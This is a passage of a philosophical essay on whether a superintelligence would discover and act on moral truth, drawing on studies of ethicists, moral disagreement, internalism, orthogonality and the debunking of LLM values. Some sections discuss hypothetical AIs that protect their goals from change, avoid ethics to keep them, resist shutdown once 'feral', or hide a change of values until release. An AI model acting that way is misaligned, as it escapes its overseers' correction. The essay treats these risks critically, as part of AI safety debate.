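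Reasoning seems to have changed ethicists' opinions about eating meat more than their behavior. About 60 percent of the ethicists surveyed said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not detectably different from the other groups.

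Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, but these ethicists did disapprove more strongly of eating meat and reported eating less of it. So the American result about meat may not apply to ethicists in general.

Comparisons of professions can't show how studying ethics changes someone, because people who worry about their own behaviour might be more likely to study it. Studying ethics could then have improved them without making them better than average. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different arguments.

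### An argument about meat

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran such an experiment in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Students read an article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in a small group for 50 minutes.

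In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the control group.

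This is some of the best evidence that moral argument can widen people's concern, in this case to animals that most of the students had been eating. The effect was modest, a fall of 7 percentage points, or about one purchase in fourteen. The researchers also couldn't tell what caused it. The article contained reasoning, but the video might have aroused disgust or pity, and the discussions might have made students want to fit in.

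The same researchers tried to separate these causes with another 730 students. All read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, but only half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The students bought less meat afterwards, while purchases stayed constant in a comparison group of 226 students who weren't given the lesson. The film didn't detectably change students' opinions, though it may have reduced their meat purchases further. So the footage probably doesn't fully explain the original result, but the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the argument and how much from the discussion.

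Arguments can also increase concern for distant people. Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey held a contest to find an argument that would persuade research participants to give away part of a possible $10 bonus. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Singer pointed out how cheaply a donor can prevent a child from going blind, and asked readers whether they would want help if the child were their own. People who read it offered $3.98 on average, compared with $2.58 for people who read a passage unrelated to charity.

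Readers of that argument probably already cared about blind children to some degree. It gave them reasons to extend that concern, as Singer's own writing usually does. None of these experiments shows whether an argument could create concern in someone who had none.

### Willingness to sacrifice and concern for strangers

For years, psychologists called people "utilitarian" if they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Someone might be willing to push because he is impartial and thinks five lives matter more than one, or because he is callous and killing doesn't bother him. Several experiments suggested that reflective people are more willing to push, but that alone doesn't show that reflection makes people impartial.

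In *"Utilitarian" judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*, Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) found that people who accepted sacrificing one person to save several were no more inclined than others to give to distant strangers or identify with humanity as a whole. They also scored higher on psychopathic traits and were more sympathetic to rational egoism.

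In 2018, Kahane's team introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two attitudes separately. *Instrumental harm* is willingness to hurt some people to help more people. *Impartial beneficence* is the belief that we should help others regardless of who they are, even if it means considerable sacrifice. In the general public, the two are only weakly related. Universal benevolence is much closer to impartial beneficence than to instrumental harm.

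In *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (2019), Valerio Capraro, Jim Everett and Brian Earp then tested how reflection affects each attitude. In three experiments with 970 people in total, they encouraged some participants to rely on intuition and others to think carefully. Relying on intuition made people less willing to accept instrumental harm, but it did not reduce their impartial beneficence.

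These results count against the hope that more thinking automatically produces more concern for strangers. They also suggest that a mind that became more reflective in the same way might lose its reluctance to harm people without coming to care about more of them. However, the experiments only encouraged people to think for a few minutes, which is a poor substitute for studying a moral philosopher such as Sidgwick.

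One particular kind of thinking does seem to help. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, those who considered this question first made choices that helped more people, including when they chose which of two charities would get a real donation.

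The exercise has impartiality built into it. Someone who doesn't know who she will be can serve her own interests only by considering everybody's. The paperclip maker could also imagine not knowing which person it would be, but it would still choose whatever led to the most paperclips.

### Does history show moral insight?

History provides a longer record of human reasoning. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Huemer argues that the spread of liberal values is evidence of moral insight. By "liberal values" he means, roughly, the views that people are moral equals, that each deserves respect, and that we should not use violence or coercion without good reason.

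Most societies once accepted slavery, wars of conquest, torture and the subjection of women. Over the last few centuries, many have turned against all of these. Huemer thinks biological evolution can't explain the change, because genes don't spread through a population that fast. He doesn't think cultural change alone explains it either, because random changes would have gone in many directions. But if some people can partly see the moral truth and gradually persuade others, we would expect societies to move in the same direction. The argument is meant to work without first assuming that liberal values are correct.

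This is a clever answer to debunkers, because natural selection would not obviously have favored concern for the equality of strangers. Its weak point is the inference that societies moved in the same direction because they were discovering the same truth. They could have done so because the same things happened to them.

Jeroen Hopster's *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence* (2020) raises this objection. As countries grow richer and safer, their people tend to become more tolerant and to value personal freedom more. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a related explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They suggest that humans evolved to become hostile to outsiders when disease, scarcity or attack threatens, and more inclusive when life is secure.

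Trade can also make tolerance profitable, since a merchant who despises foreigners loses customers. And societies did not change independently. Britain used its navy against the slave trade, empires imposed their laws on colonies, and international organisations spread the same declarations of rights. Similar constitutions in a hundred countries are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each country had written its own without outside influence.

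According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory on which moral codes reflect ways of life might explain moral agreement as well as disagreement. The philosopher John Mackie, who proposed such a theory, thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. If people also approve of equality because they live in prosperous trading societies, the spread of that approval does not support moral realism.

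A realist can reply that wealth helps people see more clearly. A frightened, hungry person is poorly placed to do ethics, just as he is poorly placed to do mathematics. This reply is reasonable, and it suggests a test. People who become poor don't stop believing in germs. If liberal values were a similar discovery, we would expect most people to keep them through a long depression or war, but if they depended on comfort, we would expect many people to lose them.

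Recent survey data also cast doubt on how general the movement is. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Values in different countries grew further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, and rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout the period, and neighbouring countries became more alike.

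Forty years is short compared with the centuries Huemer discusses, and slavery has hardly any public defenders left, even in countries that reject other liberal values. But his argument requires a broad movement in one direction, and these data better fit explanations based on wealth and shared institutions. The abolitionists' arguments give some historical support to the idea that moral argument can change societies, but there is much less support for the idea that argument alone was enough.

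### Should disagreement make us suspend judgment?

Crisp thinks we should suspend judgment when we disagree with *epistemic peers*, people equally well placed to find the answer. He includes views that still seem true to him. He calls this Pyrrhonian scepticism, after an ancient Greek school that suspended judgment about nearly everything.

The usual illustration is a restaurant bill. If you and an equally numerate friend work out your shares and get different answers, you should both be less confident until you have checked. But if ten of you do the sum and nine get the same answer, the nine can reasonably suspect that the tenth made a mistake. Philosophers divide almost evenly over the best moral theory, but nearly all of them agree that pain is bad. Those who accept this reasoning therefore have grounds to suspend judgment about the best moral theory, but not about whether pain is bad.

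Some philosophers reject the principle. One difficulty is that it seems to require its own supporters to suspend judgment about it, because many equally able philosophers disagree with them. *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement* argues that people who keep their moral views in the face of disagreement need not be dogmatic, because they can hold a moral belief while remaining humble about their grounds for it. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examines several arguments from disagreement against realism and finds that some clearly fail and none is decisive.

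Chappell objects that if two ideal reasoners disagree about ethics only because they started from different assumptions, their disagreement gives them no more reason for doubt than an imagined one would. If your thermometer gives a different reading from mine, one of them has probably gone wrong, so I have a reason to doubt mine that an imaginary thermometer wouldn't give me. But neither ideal reasoner has made an error in reasoning, so learning that the other exists gives neither of them new evidence of a mistake.

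Parfit insisted that real disagreement of this kind would be a much stronger challenge than merely possible disagreement. Chappell complains in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) that Parfit gave no argument for this, but a reader supplies one in the comments. The reader argues that if actual people who reason well start from conflicting assumptions, that is evidence that humans often get their assumptions wrong, which gives each of us a reason to doubt our own. This seems right, even for someone who can find nothing wrong with their assumptions.

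Moral philosophers do sometimes change their minds. Crisp used to defend Sidgwick's dualism and now doubts its egoist half, and Singer gave up Hare's theory after decades. In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Brian Leiter develops an argument from Nietzsche that moral philosophers' disagreements are remarkably hard to resolve. He says that lifelong Kantians never convert to Bentham's utilitarianism, or the reverse, but that may be true almost by definition, since a Kantian who converted would not be a lifelong one. Still, changes like Crisp's and Singer's are too rare to show that philosophers are converging, and Crisp himself thinks that agreement looks as far away as it did a century ago.

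Crisp's advice also applies differently to a superintelligence. He suspends judgment because he has no good reason to think himself better placed to judge than his opponents. A superintelligence might have excellent reasons to think itself better placed than any human, so human disagreement would not oblige it to suspend judgment. It could learn more from other superintelligences, if they had not all come from the same training. If machines with different histories ended up with different moral views, each would have the same reason to suspend judgment that Crisp has now.

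### From people to other minds

Humans share nearly all of their evolutionary history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, researchers increasingly think that morality has a common biological core that culture greatly modifies. We would therefore expect people to agree about much of ethics whether or not reason can discover moral truths.

This makes human agreement weaker evidence than human disagreement. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people would have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on a principle if reason could discover it, and an 80 percent chance if they merely had similar brains and upbringings. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that reason could discover the principle should become only about 53 percent confident on learning that people agree, but should drop to about 33 percent on learning that they disagree.

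Agreement with minds that had a different history would be far more informative. An unrelated species might agree with us 90 percent of the time if reason could discover the principle, but only 10 percent of the time by chance. In that case, if the species did agree, the same person should become 90 percent confident that reason can discover the principle. But a social species might not count as unrelated. Chappell points out that we should expect sympathy and altruism in animals that gain a lot from cooperation and invest heavily in their young. Similar selection pressures could therefore explain why such aliens shared our concern for friends and children, but they would less easily explain a shared belief in universal benevolence.

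Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide to whether other minds would disagree. People tire, forget, defend their reputations and die after a few decades of thought. Some disagreements that look permanent might end if the people involved could think clearly for a thousand years, and a superintelligence might settle them quickly.

The experiments on widening concern are harder to apply to a superintelligence. The students who bought less meat could already feel pity, and most people who imagine themselves in a stranger's position already care what happens to themselves. The paperclip maker could read the same article as the students and agree with every factual claim in it without becoming any more concerned about animals.

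## Would a mind that knew the moral truth act on it?

Suppose the paperclip maker accepts the moral conclusion of the students' article about meat as well as its facts, and knows as surely as it knows any theorem that killing people for paperclips is wrong. It might still kill them. The American ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey condemned eating meat far more often than other professors did, but they ate it about as often.

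### Three popular views that seem to guarantee a moral machine

In 2018 Häggström argued that three views together imply that a superintelligence would be moral. As Dung presents them, the views are that moral realism is true, that minds can know the moral truths (the denial of moral scepticism), and that sincere moral judgment is tied to motivation (a version of moral internalism).

A superintelligence would be better than we are at discovering truths, so it would discover the moral ones. It would then judge that it ought to spare people, and internalism implies that it would have some motivation to do so.

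None of these views is eccentric. Most specialists in metaethics favour realism, and moral scepticism plays only a small part in current debates. Internalism is the most disputed. In the 2020 survey, slightly more specialists favoured *externalism* (45 percent) than internalism. Externalism is the view that a person can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at all inclined to do it.

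Even if all three views are true, a mind's moral motivation may be too weak to determine what it does. A person may sincerely think they ought to go running, feel a slight desire to go, and still stay in bed. If the paperclip maker's wish to spare people has a strength of 1 and its wish for paperclips has a strength of 1,000, it will keep making paperclips, which is consistent with internalism.

Many internalists also accept only a weaker, *conditional* version, on which moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or who meet some other condition. This allows for someone who knows she ought to ring her mother but is too depressed to feel any pull to do it. But the paperclip maker isn't psychologically normal by human standards, and the dispute is over whether it must be practically rational in a sense that includes caring about morality.

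### The professor who doesn't care

Dung grants the strong version of internalism and argues that it still doesn't make a superintelligence safe. His argument relies on *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well and are completely unmoved by it. A professor of moral philosophy, for example, could write excellent papers on cruelty and give her friends wise advice, but feel no motivation to act on her own conclusions. Psychopaths may be real examples of amoralists.

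An externalist can say that this professor knows cruelty is wrong and doesn't care, but a strong internalist has to say that she isn't really making moral judgments. Perhaps, as Hare suggested, she uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, or perhaps she has never fully grasped the concept.

So internalism defines when a state counts as a moral judgment, but it doesn't predict that moral expertise will cause good behaviour. A superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgment, which, Dung remarks, "is not comforting."

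A machine incapable of genuine moral judgments could still be superintelligent. An optimist could object that it would lack a whole field of knowledge, but a superintelligence has to exceed us only in *virtually* every domain, and lacking this one wouldn't make it any worse at chemistry or war.

A machine with no moral beliefs might still predict people just as well. To guess who will try to switch it off, the paperclip maker needs to know what people think is wrong, but it doesn't need to agree with them. Similarly, a historian can predict which foods a devout person will refuse without believing that any food is unclean.

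The same difficulty affects the claim in *Against Coercion* that an AI will follow objective values if it is a genuine moral agent. If "genuine moral agent" means one that acts on moral reasons, the claim is true by definition, but it leaves open whether any particular superintelligence would be such an agent. *Against Coercion* adds that an AI whose instructions contradicted objective morality would have an obligation to disobey them, but an AI could fail to meet that obligation, as people often fail to meet theirs.

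A machine wouldn't need human feelings to act well. *Meta-ethics and AI* distinguishes moral motivation from moral intention. Someone can intend to keep a promise out of duty while having little desire to keep it. An AI might also intend to do right without the feelings or desires that usually accompany moral motivation. If it reliably formed such intentions and carried them out, that would be enough for safety. But the amoralist shows that we can't infer from a machine's skill at ethics that it would do so.

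### Would a superintelligence question its goal?

Müller and Cannon think that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity could also see that its goal was bad. They reconstruct the usual case for AI risk from two premises: people may well build a superintelligence that they can't control, and intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. Escaping human control takes *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters, whereas the premise about goals holds only for instrumental intelligence. If the word changes meaning between the premises, it doesn't follow that superintelligence threatens humanity.

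They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that winning isn't the point and let the child win.

These examples don't quite show what Müller and Cannon need. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and the adult loses on purpose because he already cares about the child. Both take a wider view to serve something they already want. Müller and Cannon also say that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it. That is probably true, but such a person could draw on hunger, loneliness and boredom when judging whether counting sand was worthwhile, and the paperclip maker has nothing similar to draw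 on.

Müller and Cannon consider what could stop a superintelligence from improving its goals: it might be unable to reflect on them, not bother to, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that humans sometimes reflect, revise and act accordingly. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect, and that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, since an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect, but expects it to revise its final goal rarely or never. Dung likewise distinguishes being able to reconsider a goal from having any motive to change it.

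Believing something is also different from caring about it. In Häggström's example, a Go-playing superintelligence could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but it might care about winning at Go and not about them.

Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. A machine with no motivation might well be harmless. The paperclip maker, however, lacks only *moral* motivation and is strongly motivated to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and deny only that such an AI would be a superintelligence in the general sense.

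### Why an agent would keep its goal

Häggström's paperclip maker judges a rival goal by the number of paperclips it would produce. If the machine expects to make a trillion by keeping its goal and a million by caring about people instead, changing would mean almost a trillion fewer paperclips. It could fully understand why people think the change would be an improvement and still have no reason to make it. This is the argument for *goal preservation*, which holds that an agent with almost any final goal usually has reason to protect that goal from change.

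The word "usually" allows for some odd exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the paperclip maker's source code. It threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts its goal. If the machine agrees, the more powerful AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal without having had any moral insight. Häggström notes that a machine using a decision theory designed partly to resist blackmail might refuse.

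People often seem to change their final goals for better reasons than this. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers still feel hungry and refuse food for a cause, so a basic drive doesn't always determine what someone does. Dung also suggests that humans and machines may simply differ in this respect, which is a safer claim. Häggström thinks our goals may be flexible because we are confused about what we want and try out different aims until one suits us. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019), he counts messy human motivation and moral realism among four challenges to the standard theory of AI goals, but finds the criticisms far from conclusive.

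The argument for goal preservation also has a gap, because it covers only changes that an agent *chooses*, and goals may change in other ways. People don't usually fall in love after checking that it would serve their existing aims. If understanding a moral truth can directly produce a new motive, the paperclip maker might begin to care about people without having approved the change.

However, a machine might suspect that studying ethics would change its goals. It would then have a reason to avoid the subject, just as a recovering gambler avoids casinos. It could leave ethics to a separate program and ask that program only for predictions of what people will do. Wanting to preserve its goals therefore gives a machine a motive to resist moral change, but to succeed it must recognise the danger in time and have some way to avoid it.

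### Do minds learn ethics and everything else together?

An optimist could avoid these problems if a machine had to acquire good motives in the course of becoming intelligent. Railton (2020) suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that the ability to respond well to evidence and the ability to respond well to ethically relevant features, such as harm, may have a common source. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove the ethical ability without damaging the rest of the system's intelligence.

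Part of Railton's evidence comes from psychopathy. According to the research he cites, psychopaths have serious deficits in attention and impulse control, and they are bad at foreseeing harmful outcomes for themselves as well as for others. This makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans or relationships.

Railton calls this evidence only "suggestive". An attention problem could impair both planning and moral learning without either depending on the other. Even if the two abilities rely on the same mechanisms in human brains, they might be separate in a machine built differently. Railton also mentions people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who may be quite intelligent by conventional measures and do well for a long time by exploiting others.

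He answers that exploiting a community is easier than building one. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the "economically rational" strategy, which leaves little room for trust. No known human community mostly plays that way. Much of what we call human intelligence depends on language and shared knowledge, which require people to be generally willing to help and believe each other. Railton makes the same point about self-driving cars, which would learn much faster if they pooled their driving data than if each kept its own for strategic advantage.

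Small children provide further evidence. By their second year they try to help adults who fail at a task, even strangers, without any promise of reward. Three- and four-year-olds in several cultures question an authority's rule if they think it is unfair or does undue harm. Railton argues that children learn ethics largely by themselves, with the same general abilities they use to learn about objects and other minds.

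Dung replies that understanding ethics is different from wanting to act on it. This doesn't fully answer Railton, because the ability he describes includes responding appropriately to harm as well as detecting it. But the evidence links intelligence to detection much better than to response. To predict what people will do, a mind has to model what they want. Railton says that an artificial system could do this without sharing their feelings, and could then give their goals weight for their own sake when choosing what to do. But a mind can also model people's goals very well without giving them that weight, as a skilled confidence trickster does.

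The evidence about cooperation also doesn't show that it would extend to everyone. A thousand copies of the paperclip maker could trust each other and share all their data, because they would all have the same goal of making paperclips. Railton acknowledges that as infants become more sophisticated they begin to favour what is familiar, and later their own group, though he thinks shared activities can counteract this. His argument gives some reason to expect intelligent systems to cooperate with partners they need, but less reason to expect them to care about anyone they don't need.

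Dung says that critics of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a mind can't acquire certain abilities unless it already has certain final goals. Railton has made this plausible for a human child, who learns from other people and depends on them for years.

### A machine that has to work out what it wants

Petersen questions whether the paperclip maker would have a settled goal to protect. Its designers can't specify in advance everything that counts as a paperclip, so it has to learn the details of its goal. But learning a *final* goal raises a problem that Petersen calls *Hume's dilemma*. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason looks like its real final goal, and if it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. In *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), he still treats this as a problem for anyone who wants machines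 to learn human values.

Petersen's solution is that a machine can assess its goals by how well they cohere with each other and with its beliefs. Coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning, but too formal to count as a goal. For example, a machine would need to revise a goal that both required and prohibited paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres, or a goal of making paperclips from a material that doesn't exist. People seem to do something similar. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and company to money, we can say that he has found a better final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and now knows what it consists of. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between these descriptions.

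The machine would also ask what its designers wanted. People want paperclips to hold paper together, so a clip would probably not count if all the paper and its readers had been turned into paperclips. This reasoning alone would make the machine much less dangerous. If the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, the machine would see that her goals also came from other people's goals, and would try to reconcile them all.

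The argument gives us more reason to doubt that a machine would interpret a vague goal stupidly than to expect it to become benevolent. A daughter may know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a dentist and still become a drummer. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek as much suffering as possible. Petersen answers that a superintelligence would have special beliefs about how blurred the boundaries between agents are. But a coherent Caligula could believe that his own boundaries were blurred and still want everyone, including himself, to suffer.

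Petersen's argument weakens the case for goal preservation. An agent can't protect its goal from change if it hasn't yet worked out what the goal is, and until then moral arguments might influence what it comes to want. Whether they would depends on what else the agent already cares about, or on whether reasons alone can motivate it.

### Can a reason move someone who has no desire for it to serve?

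David Hume thought that beliefs can't produce action by themselves. My belief that there is water in the fridge leads me to the kitchen only if I want a drink. On this *Humean* view, believing that killing is wrong will stop someone from killing only if they want to avoid doing wrong, or want something else that killing would get in the way of.

Many realists disagree. They point out that reasons change our *beliefs* without the help of a desire, because responding to evidence is part of being rational. If I learn that the shop closes at five and that it is now six, I conclude that it is closed, even if I want it to be open. Perhaps a rational agent responds to reasons for action in the same direct way. Seeing that a man's agony is a reason to help him would make her want to help. She would have a desire when she acted, as Hume said, but the reason would have produced it.

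Decision theory can make the idea that knowledge could change an agent's values seem stranger than it is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* notes that the classical theory assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that people have neglected the possibility of updating values, since nothing in the formal theory rules it out. So the mathematics doesn't show that Hume was right, but it doesn't give an agent any reason to change its values either.

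The comparison with belief has a weakness when we apply it to machines. A machine that didn't draw correct conclusions from evidence would be bad at almost everything, including making paperclips, so its builders would have to make it responsive to evidence to get any work out of it. But a machine that recognised moral reasons and ignored them might do everything else well, and its builders might never notice that it ignored them.

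The orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. In a passage Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom says Hume's view supports the thesis but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Moral beliefs might motivate every agent a little, and some agents might have other desires strong enough to overwhelm them. A commentary in *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, leans towards the view that moral beliefs can motivate, but calls it uncertain because there are decent objections to both internalism and realism.

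### What evidence would decide the matter?

Human behaviour can't easily settle this dispute, because whenever someone acts on a moral belief, a Humean can say that she must have wanted to do the right thing all along. If Humeans can always add the missing desire afterwards, no behaviour could count against Hume. Häggström gave Lindenfors a similar answer, saying that a machine that gave up paperclips for something worthier had never really had paperclips as its final goal.

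A fair test would have to establish what an agent wanted before it encountered the moral argument. This is very hard with people, since nearly all of us want to be decent to some extent. Researchers could in principle observe what a machine pursued in many situations and examine its workings for any wish to do right. They could then teach it a moral argument, check that it understood and accepted the conclusion, and see whether it gave up something it wanted when it expected no reward and thought nobody was watching.

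The researchers would need at least two comparisons. They should give some machines an equally skilful argument for the opposite conclusion, because a machine swayed by both would just be suggestible. They should also test machines with very different goals. If moral reasons move rational agents directly, good arguments should change the behaviour even of machines whose goal is to make paperclips, win at Go or find prime numbers. If Hume was right, the arguments should change only machines that already had a desire the argument could appeal to.

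If one machine after another outdid us at science and strategy but wasn't moved by its own moral conclusions, that wouldn't refute the realist, who could say that the machines weren't fully rational or hadn't truly grasped the reasons. But this reply wouldn't protect us, because builders could evidently make a superintelligence without the kind of rationality that realists have in mind.

A success would be impressive in machines that had never encountered human values, but harder to interpret in machines that had learned from human writing, because they might have picked up a wish to do right from it.

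## Would an AI's own values escape debunking, and what do present systems show?

Natural selection did not shape the paperclip maker's values, so no argument about evolution can discredit them. But it has greatly influenced the AI systems that companies actually build, through the people whose writing and judgments are used to train them. A *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. Evolved minds produced that writing, and it is full of parental love, revenge and contempt for outsiders. Developers then train the model on ratings of its answers. In the best-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people, whose values are also evolved, compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

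Models seem to inherit some of their moral views from people. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models are good at recognising statements that discriminate against animals because of their species, but often treat such statements as morally acceptable, especially when the animals are farmed. The paper suggests that the models picked up the blind spots of the societies they learned from. But models don't match human judgments exactly. People judge breaking the law for a parent differently from breaking it for a stranger. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), many models give such ties less weight than people do, or weigh them inconsistently.

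### A debunking argument about training

Street and Joyce aimed their arguments at human beliefs, but a similar argument applies to a model:

1. A model gets its moral views from human writing and from ratings.
2. Training strengthens whatever produces highly rated answers. An answer may earn a high rating because it is right, but also because it is familiar, flatters the rater or keeps the company out of trouble.
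3. So we can explain why the model has its moral views without supposing that any of them are true.
4. Unless we have some other reason to think that the writers and raters were tracking moral truth, the model's moral views lack justification.

A realist can answer that we have such a reason, because many human moral beliefs are justified and a model can learn them from us, as a student learns from a reliable textbook. That is fair, but it makes the model's moral knowledge depend on ours. If Street is right about people, the model has copied our errors, and the ratings may have added more.

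In one respect the model's position is worse than ours. Street thinks that natural selection gave people only unreflective tendencies, which culture and reflection then turned into judgments. Training, by contrast, can reward a particular sentence. A company could train a model to say that everyone's good counts equally, but it could have used the same method to make the model say that only the company's customers matter. This is much closer to Joyce's Napoleon pill than anything in human evolution is.

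The model may be better off than we are in another respect, because its designers can aim at moral truth. Natural selection could favour true moral beliefs only if they helped our ancestors reproduce, whereas a rater can ask which of two answers is morally better. But she has to answer with the values she already has, so aiming at moral truth helps only to the extent that human moral judgment is already reliable, which debunkers deny.

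Developers also train models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This part of training does track truth, and the skill it produces might carry over to ethics. Parfit and Huemer suggested much the same about human intelligence. Both suggestions have the same gap, since nothing checks the ethical results.

The argument about training is easier to test than the one about evolution, because developers can train copies of one model on different sets of ratings and compare their moral views. If the copies reached the same conclusions whatever the raters preferred, the ratings could no longer explain those conclusions. The little evidence there is suggests that a model's values follow its training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its political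 bias fell, even in scenarios that were not in its training.

### Breeding dogs and going feral

Some people expect AI development to resemble natural selection much more closely and to produce selfish machines. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Evolution usually favours creatures that protect themselves and seize resources, so Hendrycks expects competition between companies to favour AIs that do the same.

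Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet all three conditions too. Breeders wanted many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, so they killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on whether selection is blind or directed by someone who can foresee results. They call AI systems domesticated because GPT-4 did not give rise to GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild, and people still decide which systems to develop, copy and release.

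AIs would "go feral" if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous, because selection would then favour machines that resisted being switched off. They don't expect the same of an AI that redesigned itself, since it would choose its improvements with foresight.

Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial pressure need not make human selection of AI blind. They point to aviation, where competing airlines became safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. But breeders were selecting for what they wanted even when they knew nothing about DNA and their potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous.

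This is a good reply to the prediction that AI will be selfish, but it is less reassuring about safety. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention fighting dogs and military AI, which are dangerous because people want them to be.

Directed selection also doesn't answer the debunking argument. It gives a machine the traits its developers want, just as breeders gave spaniels floppy ears because people find them cute. Companies want software that follows instructions, whether or not obedience is right in a given case. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* includes scenarios with an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. Changing the details of these scenarios changed people's judgments a lot but models' judgments hardly at all, probably because training had taught the models to put instructions first.

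### An AI that debunks itself

A model can read Street's article, and it has a good deal of information about how companies train models. Dale and Saad ask what happens if a powerful AI applies debunking arguments to its own values. Even if the arguments are unsound, an AI that found them convincing might lose confidence in the belief that people matter and act on whatever values it had left.

An AI might also take a reasonable argument too far. If its developers teach it that we should give up our prejudice against other species because evolution explains it, the AI might then reject everything else that comes from the same tribal tendencies, perhaps including the importance of friends and family. Once it had learned to ask where values come from, it could also ask about its own. It would know that imperfectly rational people chose them, and that people often influence others' values in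 ways that have nothing to do with truth. Children sometimes reject their parents' religion for this reason.

Debunking removes the support for a belief, so if an AI protects people because it believes they matter, debunking that belief could undermine its reason for protecting them. An AI that simply wants paperclips can agree that its goal has no justification and still want them just as much. Designers who try to make an AI moral by giving it moral beliefs may therefore be giving it values that an argument can undermine.

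The obvious remedy is to keep such arguments away from the AI. Dale and Saad think this is unpromising:

- **Deleting the premises.** Facts about evolution and about unreliable beliefs are scattered through any large collection of text, and developers could never be sure of having found them all.
- **Blocking the reasoning.** Distrusting a belief that came from an unreliable source is also part of good science, so an AI that couldn't do it would reason badly about much else.
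- **Relying on ignorance.** A powerful AI will probably have access to the internet. It might also notice the gap in its knowledge and infer that its developers hid the arguments because they were good ones.

Hiding debunking arguments from an AI only during training could be worse, because its values would then change after its release. Training it to ignore the arguments is unlikely to work on a very capable system. If it were trained to accept them all, anyone could change its values with a clever story about where they came from. Developers could try to teach it which arguments to accept, but philosophers disagree about that. An AI could also conceal a change of mind until its release.

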